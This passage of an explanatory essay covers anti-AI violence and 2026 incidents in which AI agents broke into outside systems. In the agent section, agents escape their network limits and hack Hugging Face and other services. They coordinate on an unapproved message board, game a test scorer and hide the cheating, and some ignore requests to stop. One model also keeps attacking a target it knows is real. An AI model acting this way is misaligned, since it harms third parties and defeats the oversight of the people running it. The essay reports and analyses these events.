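Of the five attacks and plots, only the firebombing clearly fits the claim. But Moreno-Gama had posted about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of a health insurer in 2024. This suggests some hostility to powerful executives as well as fear of their technology. If the defence is right about psychosis, the case is also a poor guide to how other frightened people would behave.

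The alleged target fits de Garis's prediction that opponents of AI would assassinate company heads, though he expected organised movements to do this rather than one man. Attacking an executive is unlikely to prevent superintelligence, because colleagues and competitors can continue the work.

None of the attacks was clearly about jobs, although unemployment is one of the most familiar fears about AI. Five cases are too few to rule out future violence over job losses. Large losses may not have happened yet, and workers who still have jobs can strike or bargain instead.

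### What drives the violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter about hostility to AI, says talk of existential risk, not concern about jobs or the environment, radicalised Moreno-Gama. She wants a discussion of how such talk affects "the most vulnerable individuals". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, blames the "out of control" rhetoric of people who want to pause or stop AI. The Straits Times reports both views in *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*.

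Some evidence supports this explanation. The document that Moreno-Gama allegedly carried was about extinction, and he had joined PauseAI's online forum about two years before the attack. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports that Altman suggested a critical profile in The New Yorker that week may also have played a part. But Moreno-Gama had been interested in the dangers of AI long before the profile appeared.

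His contact with the protest groups also counts against Ball's explanation. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that none of his roughly 34 messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. Valerie Sizemore, a co-founder of Stop AI, said he had asked on its forum whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. The forum's moderators told him this would get him banned, and he never returned. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack, and Sizemore urged people to choose non-violent action.

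Besides the protest groups, executives who build AI have said for years that it could be catastrophic. After the attack, Altman himself wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified". One poll suggests that nearly half of American adults think AI is a likely cause of extinction. If that is right, the belief by itself very rarely leads to violence. The belief could still have been necessary for this attack, since a person who had never heard of the danger would not have had that reason to attack Altman.

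Some researchers put more of the blame on how companies and governments behave. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) argues that describing AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies political violence, says AI creates grievances in three areas: the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and people's social and personal lives. These grievances are more dangerous because it is often unclear who is responsible when AI harms someone, and because the technology changes faster than governments can regulate it or provide a remedy.

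Jordyn Abrams, a researcher on extremism at George Washington University, uses this framework to argue that violence grows when governments ignore legitimate complaints. She thinks moratoria could ease some of the tension. The Gibson shooting fits her argument, since it came days after officials approved a project over residents' objections, but data-centre opponents have lost in many places, including Maine, without any reported shooting. Abrams also treats the attacker as one of Gibson's constituents, which is plausible but unproven. A local moratorium would do little to reassure someone who expected AI to kill everyone.

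Abrams sees anti-AI extremism as a distinct worldview that can now contribute to violence on its own. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer at the University of Bath, says anti-technology extremism appears in many ideologies. He connects the April attacks to the vandalism of Tesla cars and dealerships in 2025, which was a response to Musk's work for the Trump administration. The firebombing best supports Abrams's view, while the White House plot fits Lubrano's better because data centres were only one of several complaints.

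Lubrano also objects to calling the attackers lone wolves, because they belong to a "digital ecosystem" even if they act alone. This seems right about Moreno-Gama, who had spent time on activists' forums. No one can check whether it is true of the Gibson shooter while the attacker remains unknown.

The rival explanations are partly about different attacks. Local grievances could explain the Gibson shooting, while fear of extinction is the more obvious explanation for the firebombing. The explanations could also combine. Somebody who thinks AI will kill everyone still has reason to campaign peacefully if that might succeed, but if companies convince them that nobody can stop AI, violence may start to look like the only option left. This is speculative, and it may oversimplify the case of a man whose lawyer says he was psychotic.

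The dispute affects what people should say about AI. If extinction is a real danger, keeping quiet about it to avoid inspiring an attacker could leave the public unprepared. The choice resembles Clark's dilemma about whether to tell governments how powerful AI may become. People who warn about extinction can at least say clearly that violence is wrong and unlikely to help.

### Surveillance of lawful opponents

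Abrams writes that American law enforcement has begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a potential national security threat, and that the Justice Department has called xAI "vital" to national security. President Trump has called the opposition a "China PR thing", a claim that experts told PolitiFact was exaggerated. A local dispute about water or electricity can thus become part of a contest between states, and officials may see residents with ordinary complaints as helping a rival.

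Broad monitoring would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose each of the 843 opposition groups has 100 members, and five of these 84,300 people would turn to violence. A screening method that caught 90 percent of the violent members and wrongly flagged only 1 percent of the rest would flag about 850 people, four or five of them dangerous. The numbers are invented, but any search for a very rare kind of person has this problem.

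Monitoring could also make violence more likely if Abrams is right about what causes violence, because people who expect the police to treat them as extremists have less reason to trust public meetings and elections. She recommends that the authorities focus narrowly on signs of violent intent. Moreno-Gama's reported question on Stop AI's forum was such a sign, and the moderators noticed it without monitoring people who were worried about their water bills.

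## How did developers and governments respond when AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026?

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. This gave AI companies an actual case of AI systems escaping their makers' control, after most of their earlier warnings had been forecasts. The companies were still under pressure to keep up with their rivals.

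OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got around both restrictions and entered parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, where they obtained some private data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

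Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

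The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, the earliest in April, in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm. The models therefore mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. An older model carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into that difference, because the models faced different tasks.

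Anthropic's view of its models worsened as it investigated. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that by 31 August the company also blamed "two alignment issues", one of them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment "of this severity".

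### What motivated the agents

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's invitation. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

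Many of these agents were working on tasks that the test's writers had unintentionally made impossible. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the right answers by cheating. They kept hacking for days because they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got the answers, but the extra hacking did not improve their scores.

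The agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer. But they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, according to the same investigation (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical".

The attack was a plain case of misalignment, but the agents were not fighting people over resources, as the AI systems in Goldstein's model of war do. The attack is more relevant to his suggestion that AI systems could act together without a government. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours. One came to assign work to many others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Most probably ran on the same model and had the same goal, which would have made cooperation easier. Even so, they interfered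 with each other's work and sometimes ignored requests to stop.

OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered, and the three investigators spent only six days on site. They used AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable", to read much of the evidence. OpenAI could remove information before publication, although METR says the company removed nothing important beyond what the report points out. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models, and it admits worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It has since called for deeper inquiries into the causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

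### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another on a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. Security staff fixed the immediate faults and testing resumed, but the people in charge of the response did not know about the message board or did not see what it meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, more than seven weeks after the first sighting. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI did not ask METR to examine how it had handled these signs.

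OpenAI already had a monitoring system that read its models' reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. The company now estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that such monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A company that monitored all its agents could run about 83 of them with the computing power needed for 100 unmonitored ones. Savings like that tempt developers in a race, but nobody has shown that OpenAI left these tests unmonitored to save money. OpenAI says it had concentrated on other work that it considered riskier, which a company with no rivals might also do.

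### What the companies stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly stopped tests of hacking skills and parts of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI announced its summer pauses on 18 August. Anthropic described its own on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Axios summarises it in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

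OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

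| Date (2026) | Who | What stopped | How long | What resumed or continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI | Research runs of its most capable models that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied | Some work soon resumed under tighter limits; much Astra work was still paused on 18 August |
| 23 July | Anthropic | All tests of hacking skills | In-house tests briefly, outside tests for several weeks | In-house tests first |
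| After the July incidents | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks | Most RL by 31 August, though some environments stayed paused |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale training and tests continued |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | The run itself |
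| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Nothing; he called for slower progress | – | Development continued |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Training, without internet access |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives 28 August as the date of the restart. The date when Anthropic's outside tests resumed is less clear. ITPro's report on Anthropic's announcement says the company was lifting that pause at the end of August, but Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* says the announcement gave no date for this.

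During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which OpenAI then fixed. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, so the attack on Hugging Face was far from the only problem. METR and Redwood said on 22 October that they had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, though it is unclear whether they found them before or after training resumed.

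OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, so anyone relying on its public statements could have believed for three weeks that its most advanced training was still on hold. Delays like this are one reason rivals may not trust each other's pauses, since a company that stops because a competitor has stopped needs to know promptly when the competitor starts again.

### How the race continued

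In February, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic still paused some work in the summer, a much smaller step than pausing model development.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that Sam Altman agreed the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept such evaluators too, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI,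 posted "Dario is right". A company can let evaluators in without slowing down, so Anthropic and OpenAI committed to the step that would hurt their position in the race least. Evaluators could still help by telling each company whether the others were keeping their promises.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model of its own over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote an essay he published on 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, in which he called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

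The companies also kept releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, the day after it described its pauses, as 9to5Mac reports in *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That model's hacking abilities had helped prompt OpenAI's summer pause. Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's essay, as Reuters reports in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

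These dates don't prove that the companies were insincere. The models were probably close to finished before the summer, and a developer can make a model safer to release while slowing work on the next one. But a customer who used only the released products might not have noticed a pause.

### What governments did

On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Credible audits might be enough to make it work if each company prefers to comply as long as the others do (a stag hunt), but it would need penalties if each company gains by breaking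 it whatever the others do (a prisoner's dilemma).

Trump opposed stronger measures, saying in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen in November, he rejected anything that would "control or stifle" the technology but also said "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

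The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Reuters confirmed this on 30 September in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios reports in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which suggests it was not a response to the break-ins.

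New York's RAISE Act, which regulates the most capable AI models, also came too early to be a response. The state had settled the law's final form by April, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Regulators can enforce such laws after a future incident, but the laws could not have affected what the companies did in the summer.

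Some politicians want much more. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, writing that this "can't wait until 2027". She was sharing a 22 November essay by Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer and one of the people who proposed MAIM, in which he warned that people could lose control of superintelligence.

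### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*). After Trump met Xi Jinping later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*).

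VOA explains "SI", short for superintelligence, as another term for what people commonly call AI, so the dialogue's title is not evidence that the two governments are discussing systems far beyond human ability.

By 11 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent was describing the AI dialogue with China as established. He expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also said the countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI and would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen.

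Trump and Xi met in China in November. This met the deadline in the sense that the two leaders spoke directly, but no separate session of the dialogue seems to have been reported. According to Bessent, they agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, though the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend.

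The warning channel may be the most useful result. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese bank during a test, officials in Beijing could easily mistake the break-in for an attack by the American government, and a quick message might prevent a crisis. But a government can only warn others about what it knows, and OpenAI did not connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until nine days after it began. The channel will therefore depend on how well companies monitor their own agents and how promptly they tell their governments.

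### Danger, publicity or convenience?

Fear of the technology explains some of what the companies did. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious runs, a week before it told the public. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins, so Anthropic could have tried to keep them quiet. It had also begun moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in early April, months before OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI imposed stricter monitoring on Astra because of what the model might be able to do, before Astra had caused any known harm.

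But neither company reacted this strongly until the July attack became public. OpenAI staff had seen agents break the rules in May, and Anthropic began searching for its own incidents two days after OpenAI's announcement. Publicity or fear of lawsuits may have pushed leaders to act when internal reports had not. The announcement may also simply have shown Anthropic a danger it had not thought to look for.

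Fear of harm and fear of liability are hard to separate because both can justify the same pause. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company $1 billion in delayed sales, and another break-in would cost it $5 billion and everybody else $50 billion. The company benefits financially from the pause if it lowers the chance of a break-in by more than 20 percentage points. Counting everybody's losses, a reduction of only about 2 points is enough. With these invented numbers, a company acting in its own interest would sometimes pause, but would skip many pauses that the public would want.

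The pauses may also have been fairly small setbacks for the developers. OpenAI's two training pauses with known dates lasted 25 days in total, about 7 percent of a year, and some of its other training continued during at least the first. OpenAI says that the security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a critical commentary on LessWrong, says Anthropic's training pause "seems smaller in magnitude" than OpenAI's. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably the largest sacrifice visible to outsiders, since OpenAI had planned to release it, but its successor was on sale by November.

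The companies do seem to have responded to danger, but they did so after a public failure and within limits that kept them in the race. Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence by publishing how much computing power each pause left idle and how long it delayed the next model. The evidence would also be stronger if a company held back after a rival had overtaken it. None of the 2026 pauses clearly tested whether a company would do this, and under the policy Anthropic adopted in February, it would not pause in that position.
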